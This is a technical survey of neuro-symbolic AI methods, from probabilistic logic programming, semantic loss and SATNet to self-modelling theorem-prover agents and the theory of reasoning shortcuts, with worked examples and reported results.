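Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that computing exact gradients is in general as hard as computing exact probabilities. This is because the derivative with respect to a fact's probability is the formula's probability with the fact true, minus its probability with the fact false. Training needs only a useful gradient, but even approximating the gradient with a guaranteed limit on the relative error is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the problem a SAT solver tackles.

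A program could sample digits according to the network's probabilities and learn from the samples that give the right sum. But with two four-digit numbers and an untrained network, even the most common sum turns up in only about one of every 10,000 samples. Correct samples become more frequent as the network becomes more confident, so sampling works best after the network has learned most of the task. In an experiment by Maene and colleagues on four-digit addition, sampled gradients were useless at first but became a good approximation after about 700 training steps. They proposed using a SAT solver to sample only combinations that satisfy the formula, which avoids wasted samples but requires repeated calls to the solver. They also found that existing approximate methods without guarantees had trouble training on problems that exact methods could still solve easily.

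### Rules as part of the loss

A rule can also be useful when it does not determine the answer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, penalised a network according to how unlikely its outputs were to satisfy a constraint. If α is the constraint and pᵢ is the network's probability for output i, the semantic loss is, up to a constant factor:

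L(α, p) = −log Σ (over every assignment x that satisfies α) Π (xᵢ true) pᵢ × Π (xᵢ false) (1 − pᵢ)

The sum is the probability of satisfying α if each output is drawn independently, the same kind of quantity that DeepProbLog calculates. If exactly one of two labels must apply and the network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the probability that exactly one applies is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and the loss is −ln 0.58 = 0.54. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 reduce the loss to 0.02, but so do 0.01 and 0.99. The constraint pushes the network to commit to one label without determining which, so the network also needs some labelled examples.

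With 100 labelled MNIST images and the rest unlabelled, the semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. Ladder networks, the leading purely neural method, reached 98.9%. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the semantic loss reached 86.7% and ladder networks 81.5%. A much simpler penalty on uncertain predictions reached 96.3% on the same MNIST task, so most of the gain there came from encouraging confident predictions rather than from logic.

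Semantic loss helped more in a task with a complicated constraint. Xu and colleagues used 1,600 examples to train, validate and test networks that marked the shortest path through a four-by-four grid with some links removed. An ordinary network produced a valid path in 7% of cases and the correct one in 5.6%. With semantic loss, 70% of paths were valid and 28.5% were correct, though accuracy on individual links fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%. Three in ten outputs were still not valid paths because the constraint applied only during training. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) notes that semantic loss is also limited to propositional logic, whereas DeepProbLog handles first-order rules.

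Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, apply first-order rules during training and avoid counting combinations. They give statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1, as fuzzy logic does. Objects are vectors of numbers, and a predicate such as Pedestrian is a network that maps a vector to a truth value. In one common version, with a and b as truth values:

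- "not a" is 1 − a
- "a and b" is ab
- "a or b" is a + b − ab
- "if a then b" is 1 − a + ab

For an object that scores 0.9 as a pedestrian and 0.4 as a person, the earlier rule that every pedestrian is a person gets a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. The truth values aᵢ for all n objects are then combined into one value for the whole rule, for instance as 1 − √(Σ(1 − aᵢ)² / n), which gives large violations more weight than a plain average would. Training adjusts the networks to make all the rules as true as possible.

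In 2017 Ivan Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez tested the method on photographs of objects and their parts, with rules about which parts belong to which objects. For indoor objects, it scored 0.80 on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, compared with 0.76 for the object detector that supplied its input. At matching parts to objects, it scored 0.60, compared with 0.17 for a hand-written rule based on how much their regions of the image overlapped.

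This faster method can give logically equivalent formulas different values. "A and A" means the same as A, but if A has a truth value of 0.9, the formula gives 0.81. The way a rule is written can therefore affect how a network trains. Xu and colleagues saw an extreme case when they tried a fuzzy version of the rule that exactly one label applies. One way of writing the rule gave the same value for every network output, and so no gradient, while the other gave almost no gradient. Semantic loss avoids this problem because it depends only on which combinations satisfy the rule.

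### Learning the rules as well

The methods described so far all start from rules that a person has written. In 2017 Tim Rocktäschel and Sebastian Riedel described neural theorem provers, which can learn rules along with the meanings of symbols. An ordinary prover can apply a rule about grandfathers only to a fact that uses the word "grandfather". A neural theorem prover gives each symbol a vector and lets any two symbols match with a score, such as exp(−d), where d is the distance between their vectors. If "grandfather" and "grandpa" are 0.1 apart, their score is 0.90, while two symbols at a distance of 3 score 0.05.

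A proof takes the score of its weakest match, and a conclusion takes the score of its best proof. To learn a rule, the prover starts with a template such as "R₁(x, y) if R₂(x, z) and R₃(z, y)", in which R₁, R₂ and R₃ are vectors with no fixed meaning. Training moves them towards the vectors of real relations until the template can be read as a rule. One such rule is that a place inside a region is also inside whatever contains that region.

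Rocktäschel and Riedel tested this on a database of countries, their neighbours and the regions they belong to. In the hardest version, the prover had to infer a country's continent from its neighbours' regions. It scored 57 out of 100 on a measure of precision and recall, compared with 48 for ComplEx, a method that learns vectors without proofs. Training the two together raised the score to 77, though with a standard deviation of 17 between runs. Because nearly everything matches everything else to some degree, the number of partial proofs grows quickly, which limited the method to small databases. The input was already symbolic, so these experiments did not test perception.

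In 2019, Po-Wei Wang, Priya Donti, Bryan Wilder and Zico Kolter published SATNet, which addressed both perception and rule learning. It is a network layer based on MAXSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. A true-or-false variable cannot change gradually, so SATNet replaces each variable with a vector of length one that can point in any direction. A fixed vector t represents "true", and −t represents "false".

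For the clause "A or B", with vectors a and b, the layer measures the squared length of a + b − t. If A and B are both true, this is the squared length of t, which is 1. If only one is true, it is also 1. If both are false, the sum is −3t and the squared length is 9. Minimising the total over all clauses therefore favours assignments that satisfy them:

minimise Σⱼ ‖Σᵢ sᵢⱼ vᵢ‖², with every vector vᵢ of length one

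Here sᵢⱼ encodes how variable i appears in clause j, and t is one of the vectors. The angle between a variable's vector and t then gives the probability that the variable is true. SATNet learns the numbers sᵢⱼ by backpropagation through the solution of the minimisation, without being given the clauses.

SATNet learned Sudoku from 9,000 puzzles without being given the rules, then solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. The better of two convolutional networks solved 15.1%. In the visual version, images of handwritten digits replaced the given numbers, and a convolutional network read them and passed its outputs to SATNet. This combination solved 63.2% of the puzzles, while a purely convolutional system solved 0.1%. Wang and colleagues estimated that even a perfect Sudoku solver would have solved only about 75% with a typical digit reader, because a single misread digit makes the solution wrong.

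In 2020 Oscar Chang, Lampros Flokas and Hod Lipson showed that the visual result depended on labels leaked during training. It therefore did not show, as it had seemed to, that a system could discover both the rules and the meanings of its symbols from finished examples. The training target was the whole completed grid, including the cells whose digits were already visible in the image. For those cells, the target was the correct label for the picture, so it trained the digit reader directly. When Chang and colleagues removed these labels, accuracy on visual Sudoku fell from 63.2% to 0%.

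The critique does not undermine the finding that SATNet learned something like the rules of Sudoku from symbols. SATNet failed at grounding, which is the task of linking each image to the right symbol. In DeepProbLog's digit addition, a fixed rule helps establish what each image means, but in visual Sudoku SATNet had to learn the rules before its symbols had any meaning. In 2021 Sever Topan, David Rolnick and Xujie Si sorted the digit images into clusters without labels before training SATNet, which could then solve visual Sudoku without the leak.

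### Questions about coloured shapes

Most pictures show a varying number of objects, unlike digits and Sudoku grids, which have a fixed layout. CLEVR is a set of computer-generated pictures of simple solid shapes, with questions such as how many red cubes there are or what colour the object behind the sphere is. In 2019 Jiayuan Mao, Chuang Gan and colleagues trained the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner on CLEVR's pictures, questions and answers, without labels for the colours or shapes of individual objects or examples of how to break down a question.

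The system works in three steps:

1. A vision network locates the objects and produces a vector for each.
2. A second network translates the question into a short program, such as: select the red objects, select the cubes among them, count.
3. The program runs on probabilities. Each concept, such as "red", has a learned vector, and an object's probability of being red depends on how closely its own vector, after a learned transformation for colour, lines up with the vector for "red".

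Suppose the program has to count red cubes among three objects, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for "red" and 0.95, 0.2 and 0.9 for "cube". It takes the smaller probability for each object, giving 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and adds them up. The total is 1.2, so the closest answer is 1. Gradients pass through all of this arithmetic, so a wrong count corrects the vectors for "red" and "cube". Because gradients can't pass through the choice of program, the researchers trained the translator by trial and error, rewarding programs that led to correct answers. They began with simple questions about single objects and introduced relations and longer questions later, so the system could learn words like "red" before it had to combine them in a chain of steps.

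The Concept Learner answered 98.9% of CLEVR questions correctly, the same score as MAC, a purely neural system with no separate program. However, it needed less data, coming close to that score with only a tenth of the training images. Besides its training labels, it relied on a list of program operations designed by people and an object detector trained on several thousand pictures with boxes drawn around the objects. CLEVR's clean scenes, with their handful of colours and shapes, are also closer to the room that Shakey's designers built for their robot than to ordinary photographs.

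### Speed and scale by 2026

Scallop, which Jiani Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs less computation than exact inference because it keeps only the k most probable proofs of each conclusion. In the three-digit example above, setting k = 1 keeps the pair 1 + 1 and estimates P(sum = 2) as 0.35, while k = 2 adds the pair 2 + 0 and gives 0.39. The exact value is 0.42. With k = 1, the calculation ignores the other digits, so an early wrong guess can persist. Scallop's designers reported that it scaled much better than DeepProbLog without losing accuracy on their tasks, and that it beat two neural systems by 12 and 22 percentage points on multi-step reasoning questions about real photographs.

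In 2026, Sinha and colleagues compared DeepProbLog and Scallop with DomiKnowS, which treats rules mainly as constraints for an optimiser. The tasks were the question about red shapes and blue circles, sums of two MNIST digits, facts about three people and three locations, and properties of two lists of six numbers. The table gives the average training time per example in milliseconds.

| Task | DomiKnowS | DeepProbLog | Scallop |
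|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 37.7 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| People and locations | 14.9 | 20.7 | 1.5 |
| Two lists of numbers | 77.5 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Red shape above a blue circle | 81.0 | 755.1 | 13.2 |

DeepProbLog is as fast as its successor, Scallop, on digit addition. On pictures with a few shapes, it takes 57 times as long because it has to apply the rule to every ordered pair of objects. At 755 milliseconds per picture, DeepProbLog takes about 13 minutes to go through 1,000 pictures once. It would take more than ten days to go through 1.2 million, the size of ImageNet, while Scallop would take between four and five hours. LEFT, a 2023 system from a team that included several of the Concept Learner's designers, needed only 6.2 milliseconds per picture, but it handles only questions that connect language to images. The comparison suggests that the general-purpose tools are practical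 for small problems, and that researchers still use small problems to compare them.

*SoftReason* (AbdAlmageed, July 2026) addresses a larger task, answering questions about photographs of named people using one or more facts from the Wikidata database, such as where somebody was born. The system keeps a table with a probability for every possible fact that links two candidates through one of 100 relations. It combines two facts by multiplying their probabilities, and it learns which relations to combine instead of following hand-written rules. If a fact has a probability of 0.3 and a combination supports it with 0.5, its new probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Because probabilities can only rise, the system cannot undo an early mistake through later reasoning.

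SoftReason answered 94.3% of the test questions correctly, compared with 62.4% for the best earlier system it was compared with. Several details make that gap hard to interpret. SoftReason chose among 20 candidates for each question, but AbdAlmageed took the other systems' scores from earlier publications, so those systems may not have had the same shortlist. SoftReason also scored higher on questions that needed two facts (98.2%) than on those that needed one (93.2%), the opposite of what one would expect if combining facts were the difficult part. No test question needed three facts.

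The shortlist also keeps the computation manageable. With 20 candidates and 100 relations, the table has 40,000 entries, but with 10,000 candidates it would have ten billion, and the work of combining facts grows even faster. SoftReason uses Wikidata's facts only during training. When it answers a question, it works from the photograph alone, so facts about the person have to come from the network's weights. Correcting a wrong birthplace would therefore mean retraining the network, whereas in DeepProbLog someone can correct a written fact or rule by editing a line of the program.

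## Theorem provers applied to an agent's own perception, 2015 to 2021

DeepProbLog and its successors reason about what a picture shows, using rules about digits, shapes or people but not about the program that interprets the picture. Between 2015 and 2021, three research projects also gave a theorem prover or solver information about the agent's own states. One prover received a statement that its robot had just spoken, another received the distances between colours in a program's memory, and a solver chose the weights of the network that supplied its facts.

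### A robot that deduces it can speak

In 2005 the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a puzzle as a test of self-consciousness for machines. Each of three robots receives one pill from a set of five. Three pills are harmless, and two "dumbing pills" leave a robot unable to speak. A tester asks the robots which pill they received and accepts no answer without a proof. At first no robot has any evidence, but a robot that hears itself say "I don't know" can deduce that its pill was harmless.

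In 2015 Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, described a demonstration with three Naos, which are small humanoid robots. The researchers tapped each robot on the head in place of giving it a pill, and muted two of them. Each robot could call a theorem prover for a logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends or ought to do. In words, the proof needs four premises:

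1. Everyone knows that a robot that takes a dumbing pill does not speak afterwards.
2. The robots took their pills at time t₂, before the first answer at time t₄.
3. At t₄, I said "I don't know".
4. If an agent knows that p rules out q, and knows q, then it knows that p is false.

The first attempt at a proof fails because premise 3 is missing. All three robots then try to say "I don't know", but only one makes a sound. That robot's program adds premise 3 and runs the prover again. Premises 1 and 2 imply that a dumbing pill at t₂ would have prevented speech at t₄. Since the robot did speak, it uses premise 4 to conclude that it knows it took no dumbing pill, and says, "Sorry, I know now!"

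The deduction is easy once premise 3 is available. To obtain that premise from sound, a robot has to detect speech, recognise the voice as its own rather than a good imitation, and record the result as a fact about "I". In a simulated version of the test, the researchers skipped these steps and supplied the finished formula. Their logic has an operator for perception, but the prover they used did not include it. They report that the third physical robot could hear itself, but do not describe how it processed the sound. The tester's question calls the robot R3, and none of the six formulas they list for the proof equates R3 with "I", so some other part of the logic or the program has to make that link.

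The same laboratory had already simulated the mirror test, in which an animal or machine has to discover a mark on its own head by looking at its reflection. The simulated robot, Cogito, is given the premise that an agent who twice makes the same movement as Cogito at the same moment is Cogito's reflection. A second premise is that if the reflection has a red mark, Cogito has one too. The prover concludes that Cogito has a mark and should wipe it off. In both tests, people wrote the premises that connect the evidence to "I", so the tests show that a prover can use such premises, but not how a machine could acquire them.

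The Christian Science Monitor's *Experimental robot shows signs of self-awareness* was one of several news reports on the Nao demonstration in July 2015. REINS, a project at Utrecht University, called such claims a "gross exaggeration" in *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015). The robots needed only some well-known patterns of reasoning and a memory of what they had said, which is not the sort of self-observation that seems relevant to self-consciousness. Even a robot that observed its own reasoning would meet at most a necessary condition for self-consciousness. Bringsjord did not believe that the robots were self-conscious either, because he holds that self-consciousness requires felt experience, which he thinks no machine can have.

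### An agent that cannot name its colours

*A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) uses a theorem prover to study why people find their experiences hard to describe. Illusionists hold that experience lacks the special inner qualities people believe it has, and that a theory of consciousness should explain why people believe it has them. Critics had complained that such theories lacked detail. Muehlhauser picked some proposed mechanisms, and Buck Shlegeris wrote a program that implements simplified versions of them.

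The program accepts two kinds of typed command. With one, the user tells the program that it has "experienced" a colour, given as a number from 0 to 255, which the program stores in memory. The numbers form a wheel, so 255 and 0 are neighbours. With the other, the user asks a question. To answer it, the program passes its axioms to Z3, an SMT solver that serves here as a theorem prover. Z3 also receives the size of the difference between any two stored numbers, but not the numbers themselves.

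Suppose the agent experiences 20 (a red), 40 (an orange) and 140 (a blue). Z3 can then use three distances:

- first to second colour: 20
- second to third colour: 100
- first to third colour: 120

Many sets of numbers fit these distances. Adding the same amount to all three colours rotates them around the wheel without changing any distance, so 21, 41 and 141 also fit. A mirror image, such as 236, 216 and 116, fits too. With 256 positions and two directions, there are 512 possibilities. Z3 can prove a statement that is true in all of them and refute one that is false in all of them. If a statement is true in only some, Z3 reports that both the statement and its negation are possible.

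| Question | True in how many of the 512? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the first colour the same as the second? | 0 | No |
| Is the first colour more similar to the second than to the third? | 512 | Yes |
| Is the first colour 20? | 2 | I don't know |

The agent also assumes, as an axiom, that every colour it has experienced has some definite value. It therefore concludes that its first colour has a quality of its own, but it can describe that quality only by comparison with other colours. Muehlhauser compares this to a 1990 explanation by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which the later stages of human colour processing receive patterns of difference but not the original data, and have no information about what was lost. Similarly, the agent has no axioms about how its prover works or why the numbers are missing.

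The ambiguity resembles the one in DeepProbLog's coin task, where "same" or "different" could not determine which side was heads. A few labels would remove it here too. If the first colour were fixed at 20 in Z3, the second could still be either 40 or 0. Fixing the second at 40 as well would leave 140 as the only possible value for the third.

The agent also finds it possible that two people have inverted spectra, so that ripe tomatoes give one of them the experience that grass gives the other, although both call tomatoes red. Suppose one agent stores three hues as 20, 40 and 140, and a second stores them as 148, 168 and 12, each shifted halfway round the colour wheel. The distances between the hues are the same for both agents, so they give the same answer to every question about similarity. The axioms require only that other agents experience the same relations between colours. When asked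 whether any two agents must experience a given hue alike, Z3 finds that both this and its denial are possible.

The program translates that same reply as "I don't know" when the question is about the number 20. When the question is about inverted spectra, Muehlhauser interprets the reply as a judgment that they are possible, but Z3 has established only that the axioms do not rule them out.

### Why it concludes that it cannot be mistaken

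People commonly think that they can be wrong about the world but not about what they are experiencing. The agent reaches the same conclusion through a mechanism proposed by the philosopher François Kammerer in 2016. He suggests that people have an innate theory of perception. According to this theory, an experience of a thing is accurate if the thing is present. It is an illusion if the person is affected in the same way but the thing is absent. Now apply the theory to an experience of an experience:

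1. Suppose that somebody has only the illusion of experiencing red.
2. They are then affected in the same way as in an accurate case, but are not experiencing red.
3. In an accurate case, a person is experiencing red.
4. So anybody who is affected in that way is experiencing red.
5. The person in step 1 is therefore both experiencing red and not experiencing it, which is a contradiction.

Step 4 would fail for a tomato, because being affected as if by a tomato doesn't mean a tomato is there. It works for experiences only if having an experience is nothing more than being affected in a certain way. That assumption comes from the innate theory, which could be wrong.

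The agent's conclusion that it could not be mistaken about its experience also doesn't depend on how well its memory works. If a fault changed the stored 20 to 90, the agent would give wrong answers about similarity but still reach the same conclusion. Rules that look for a perception model's errors came later. Muehlhauser wrote that an agent whose judgment was clearly mistaken would have illustrated illusionism better, but he and Shlegeris decided against the extra work.

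### What first-order logic could not express

The project made Muehlhauser less optimistic about this kind of research. He had guessed that in about 20% of cases, programming a proposed mechanism would lead to an interesting discovery, such as a hidden incoherence or a much simpler alternative. After implementing a few, he lowered that estimate. Much of the work went into code that the prover needed but that did not help explain consciousness. He had hoped that a series of more elaborate agents might leave researchers struggling to name a feature of human consciousness that the software lacked. He now thought that even five mechanisms would be too few to show this, and that hardly anybody would read a full explanation of ten. He and Shlegeris did not plan to continue.

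Nearly all the complexity was in the axioms. In an appendix, Shlegeris reports that Z3 often failed to prove a theorem unless he phrased it in a very specific way. He also gives three examples of ideas he could not express properly in first-order logic.

One was communication between agents. He wanted the prover to show that two agents could never find out whether their experiences matched, whatever they asked each other. He thought modal logic, which adds operators for notions such as necessity and knowledge, could express this. The Nao experiment used a modal logic.

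An agent that reasons in first-order logic also cannot hold a belief by default, because a new premise can never cancel an earlier conclusion. Most people casually assume that others see colours as they do, until somebody explains inverted spectra and they realise that they have no proof. Special logics for default beliefs exist, but Shlegeris doubted that they would come close to human reasoning, which he regards as a set of fallible rules of thumb on top of something like probability.

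The agent also could not describe its own deductions. The philosopher David Armstrong suggested in 1968 that when people fail to perceive that a thing has some property, they sometimes conclude that they perceive it to lack that property. Stating that the agent does this requires a logic that can refer to inferences, but the agent's axioms refer only to colours, experiences and other agents. This limitation matters most for self-interpretation, which requires a system to draw conclusions about its own reasoning. Shlegeris said that Z3 is designed for complicated problems in simple logics, while the project had simple problems that needed complicated logics.

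### A search for a theory of sensor data

The colour agent's perception was a list of typed numbers, so it had no learned network to interpret, and people had written all its axioms. Richard Evans, of DeepMind and Imperial College London, addressed the second limitation with a program that searches for its own axioms. In *Making sense of sensory input*, Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) called it the Apperception Engine, after a philosophical term for combining sensations into a coherent whole.

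The engine receives a sequence of sensor readings, some of which may be missing. It looks for a theory of initial facts, rules and constraints that generates the whole sequence. Some rules derive other facts about the same moment, and others derive facts about the next. A fact stays true until something incompatible with it becomes true. STRIPS used a similar convention for the frame problem, but it needed a list of the facts that each action deletes. The engine doesn't need one because the constraints determine which facts are incompatible.

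Many theories can fit a short sequence, so the engine also imposes four "unity conditions". Evans (2020) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Kant's Cognitive Architecture*, that Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* inspired them. Chains of relations must link all objects, every property must exclude some alternative (as "on" excludes "off"), each state must obey all the constraints, and causal rules must connect each state to the next. Of the theories that meet these conditions, the engine prefers the one with the fewest statements in its initial facts and rules.

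Here is an example with two sensors, a and b, in which question marks stand for missing readings.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

One theory adds an unobserved third sensor, c. The three sensors form a ring, and each passes its state to the next at every step. If a and b start on and c starts off, this reproduces every reading in the table. It also fills the gaps, with a off at step 5, b off at step 9, and both on at steps 1 and 10. The theory has a size of 12, counting six initial facts and two rules with three statements each. A rival theory without the extra sensor needs three invented properties and has a size of 16.

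To find such theories, the engine tries templates that limit a theory's size, starting with the simplest template. For each one, a solver looks for the simplest theory that fits the input. Evans and colleagues tested the engine on simple grid patterns, rhythms and nursery tunes, number and letter sequences from intelligence tests, objects that disappear behind others, and tasks that combine touch with vision. Each input was tiny, at less than 300 bits. They report that the engine clearly outperformed neural networks and reached human level on the intelligence-test sequences, and that dropping any of the four unity conditions made it less accurate. They described it as a general-purpose system, but *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) qualified this because people had supplied a little knowledge for each type of task, such as the order of the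 alphabet.

### Solving for the network and the theory together

This version needed input that was already symbolic, such as "sensor a is on". *Making sense of raw input* (Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2021) extended it to pixels. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks had replaced strict logic with arithmetic so that training could adjust a network through the rules, whereas the extended engine turns the network into logic.

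"Making Sense of Raw Input" (2021) uses a binary neural network, in which every weight and activation is 0 or 1. A unit switches on if at least half of its inputs equal their weights. With inputs 1, 0, 1 and weights 1, 1, 1, two of the three match, so the unit switches on. Logical rules can express this computation exactly, so a single logic program can contain both the network and the theory that explains the input sequence. The solver then finds the weights and the theory's rules at the same time, without gradients. If the network's output is ambiguous between p and q, the solver receives the statement "p or q" and can use the rest of the sequence to resolve it.

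The network can give every input the same label, which makes the theory trivially simple. DeepProbLog had a similar problem when it classified every digit as 0. The engine therefore gives each solution a penalty equal to the size of its theory plus, for every input in the sequence, the base-2 logarithm of the number of different inputs that share its label.

Suppose the hidden sequence is ababab, where 00 and 01 both stand for a, and 10 and 11 both stand for b. The engine receives only 00, 10, 01, 11, 01, 10. If the network sorts the four bit strings into two pairs, p and q, the theory is that p comes first and that p and q alternate, which has size 5. Each of the six inputs shares its label with one other bit string, so each adds a penalty of log₂ 2 = 1, and the total score is −5 − 6 = −11. If the network labels everything p, the theory shrinks to size 1, but the penalty for each input rises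 to log₂ 4 = 2, and the total is −1 − 12 = −13. The first solution scores higher, so the engine correctly selects it.

In one of the three kinds of task that Evans and colleagues tried, handwritten digits formed sequences such as 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 4, 1. The network rated one image as more likely to be a 6 than a 1, but the simplest theory of the whole sequence required a 1, so the engine read it as a 1. This network had been trained beforehand and its weights were frozen, so the theory could override its output but not change the network. Accuracy held up with a few ambiguous images, but fell when sequences averaging 12 images contained ten ambiguous ones.

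The engine did learn the weights in a test on Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes blocks around a grid. Each frame was a noisy black-and-white image of 20 × 20 pixels. The researchers told the engine how to divide the image into 16 tiles and how many types of object there were, but not what the objects looked like or how they moved. Predictions had to be perfect to count, because a model that is right 99% of the time at each step has only a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right.

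The engine was given up to 17 steps from each of ten 22-step recordings. On three recordings, its theory predicted all the remaining steps. Inspection showed that one of these three theories is correct for Sokoban grids of any size with any number of blocks, although it omits the rules about when a move is allowed, such as that the player can't push one block into another. Learning a game's general rules from at most 17 small pictures is impressive, but one correct theory in ten attempts is far from reliable. Neural networks improved with more recordings but never reached perfect accuracy.

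In the last task, the engine received strings of bits with no markers showing where one symbol ended and the next began. It tried several symbol lengths and numbers of labels. For all six strings, the highest-scoring solution correctly predicted the rest of the string.

The main obstacle is scaling to larger problems. Processing the 17 Sokoban frames took 48 hours and 5 gigabytes of memory on a four-core desktop computer, because the number of facts the solver must handle grows exponentially with the length of the theory. The engine also assumes that the world follows discrete rules without exceptions, so it cannot learn that something normally happens, much as Shlegeris could not give his agent default beliefs.

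### What reaches the reasoner

What each agent can conclude about itself depends on the facts that its reasoner receives. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the researchers had programmed two of the Nao robots to keep silent. A prover with access to that setting in the robots' software could have solved the puzzle immediately, without any audio. If Z3 received the colour agent's stored numbers, the agent's answer would change from "I don't know" to "yes". It would still conclude that inverted spectra were possible, unless Z3 also received the numbers that other agents had stored. An agent may report that it cannot describe an internal state only because its reasoner lacks data held elsewhere in the same program.

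Access to its own network does not by itself lead a system to describe that network. The Apperception Engine's solver handles every weight of its network as a logical fact, but it looks for a theory of the sensor data. In Sokoban, the engine invented a property that applies to a block when the player moves south from the cell above it, and that makes the block move south too. Anyone who reads logic programs can tell that the property means "being pushed south". Evans and colleagues think it reasonable, even inevitable, to attribute beliefs to the engine on this basis. If so, its beliefs are about blocks and the player, not about the network that recognises them.

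When the inputs are strings of three bits, people can describe the network themselves by listing all eight inputs and their labels. A Sokoban tile has 25 binary pixels, so the list would have about 34 million entries and be useless as an explanation. It is more practical to use a solver to check specific properties of the network's weights, such as whether changing one pixel could ever change the label from block to empty cell. Researchers had already used solvers to verify properties of binary networks, and other work since 2017 has applied them to ordinary trained networks.

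## Right answers from wrong concepts, 2020 to 2026

A solver can prove that changing one pixel never turns the label "block" into "empty cell", but the proof is of little use if the network gives the label "block" to something else. A system can learn the wrong meanings for its concepts and still give the right answers, as with the swapped coins in DeepProbLog's tests. These reasoning shortcuts are the main evidence against the claim that neuro-symbolic systems are interpretable by construction. Supporters often make that claim because each decision follows from named concepts such as "pedestrian" by rules that a person can read. Researchers developed a formal theory of reasoning shortcuts from 2023 onward, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) brings together the theory and the proposed remedies.

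### Two bits and a red light

Suppose a network reads images of handwritten bits, one at a time. Each training example is a pair of images labeled only with the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The network can assign bit values to images of 0 and images of 1 in four ways.

| Image of 0 read as | Image of 1 read as | XOR for 0,0 | XOR for 0,1 | XOR for 1,0 | XOR for 1,1 |
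|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct reading and the flipped reading both match every label. More training data cannot distinguish them, because the data already cover every possible pair.

A driving system can also get the right answer from wrong concepts. BDD-OIA is a dataset of dashcam images labelled with what the car should do. In a simplified version, the car must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels every pedestrian as a red light still correctly outputs "stop" every time.

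This does no harm if only the decision matters and the rules and surroundings stay the same. But suppose an engineer reuses the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance then drives on when there are pedestrians in the road.

### Defining and counting shortcuts

Let g stand for the true concepts in an image, such as "pedestrian: yes, red light: no", and let β be the rules, treated as a function from concepts to a label. A trained network then amounts to a map α from the true concepts to the ones it reports. The map α is a reasoning shortcut if it meets three conditions:

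1. α is not the identity, so it misreports at least one combination of concepts.
2. The network is able to learn α.
3. β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, so the rules still give the right label.

For maps that send each combination to a single result, the number of shortcuts is:

Σ (over every map α the network can learn) [β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

The square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the final −1 excludes the intended map. A total above zero means the task has shortcuts.

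If the training data include every combination of concepts and the network can learn any map, each of the M combinations that lead to the same label can be mapped to any of those M. Each label therefore contributes a factor of Mᴹ to the number of maps that fit. A network that reads both bits of the XOR task at once has 2² × 2² = 16 maps that fit, of which 15 are wrong. In the driving task, three combinations mean "stop" and one means "go", so 3³ × 1 = 27 maps fit. If a third concept is added for green lights, and "go" is allowed only on green with no pedestrian and no red light, seven combinations mean "stop" and 7⁷ = 823,543 maps fit.

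For larger tasks, a tool called countrss translates the conditions into a propositional formula and estimates how many solutions it has. To keep the formula small enough, the tool assumes that the network extracts each concept separately.

Marconato and colleagues trace the number of shortcuts to four causes. The first is the rules. With two binary concepts, the label 2C₁ + C₂ is different for each combination, so it allows no shortcuts, whereas "C₁ or C₂" gives the same label for three of the four combinations. The second is the range of combinations in the training data. If the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because the network must read 5 correctly to get 5 + 5 right, and the other sums then determine 4, 3 and 2. The remaining causes are the training objective, which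 may not penalise wrong concepts, and the range of maps the network can learn. Reading each bit separately, for example, cuts the number of shortcuts in the XOR task from 15 to one.

The count is the same for all the main neuro-symbolic tools. DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and semantic loss share these shortcuts because they all agree with the rules when the network is certain of its concepts. For the probabilistic tools, a count of zero guarantees that a network that fits the labels perfectly has the right concepts, at least in the idealised case of unlimited, error-free data.

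### What label accuracy can guarantee

In 2024 Xiao-Wen Yang and colleagues proved that low error on labels does not, in general, limit the error on concepts. Their proof uses a quantity called knowledge complexity, the average number of concept combinations that a label rules out. In the XOR task, each label rules out two of the four combinations, and the maximum is three, which would leave a single possibility. Whenever the average is below the maximum, some network has zero loss on the labels and an arbitrarily large loss on the concepts. An example is a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true values, so it grows without limit as the network becomes more certain of the wrong ones.

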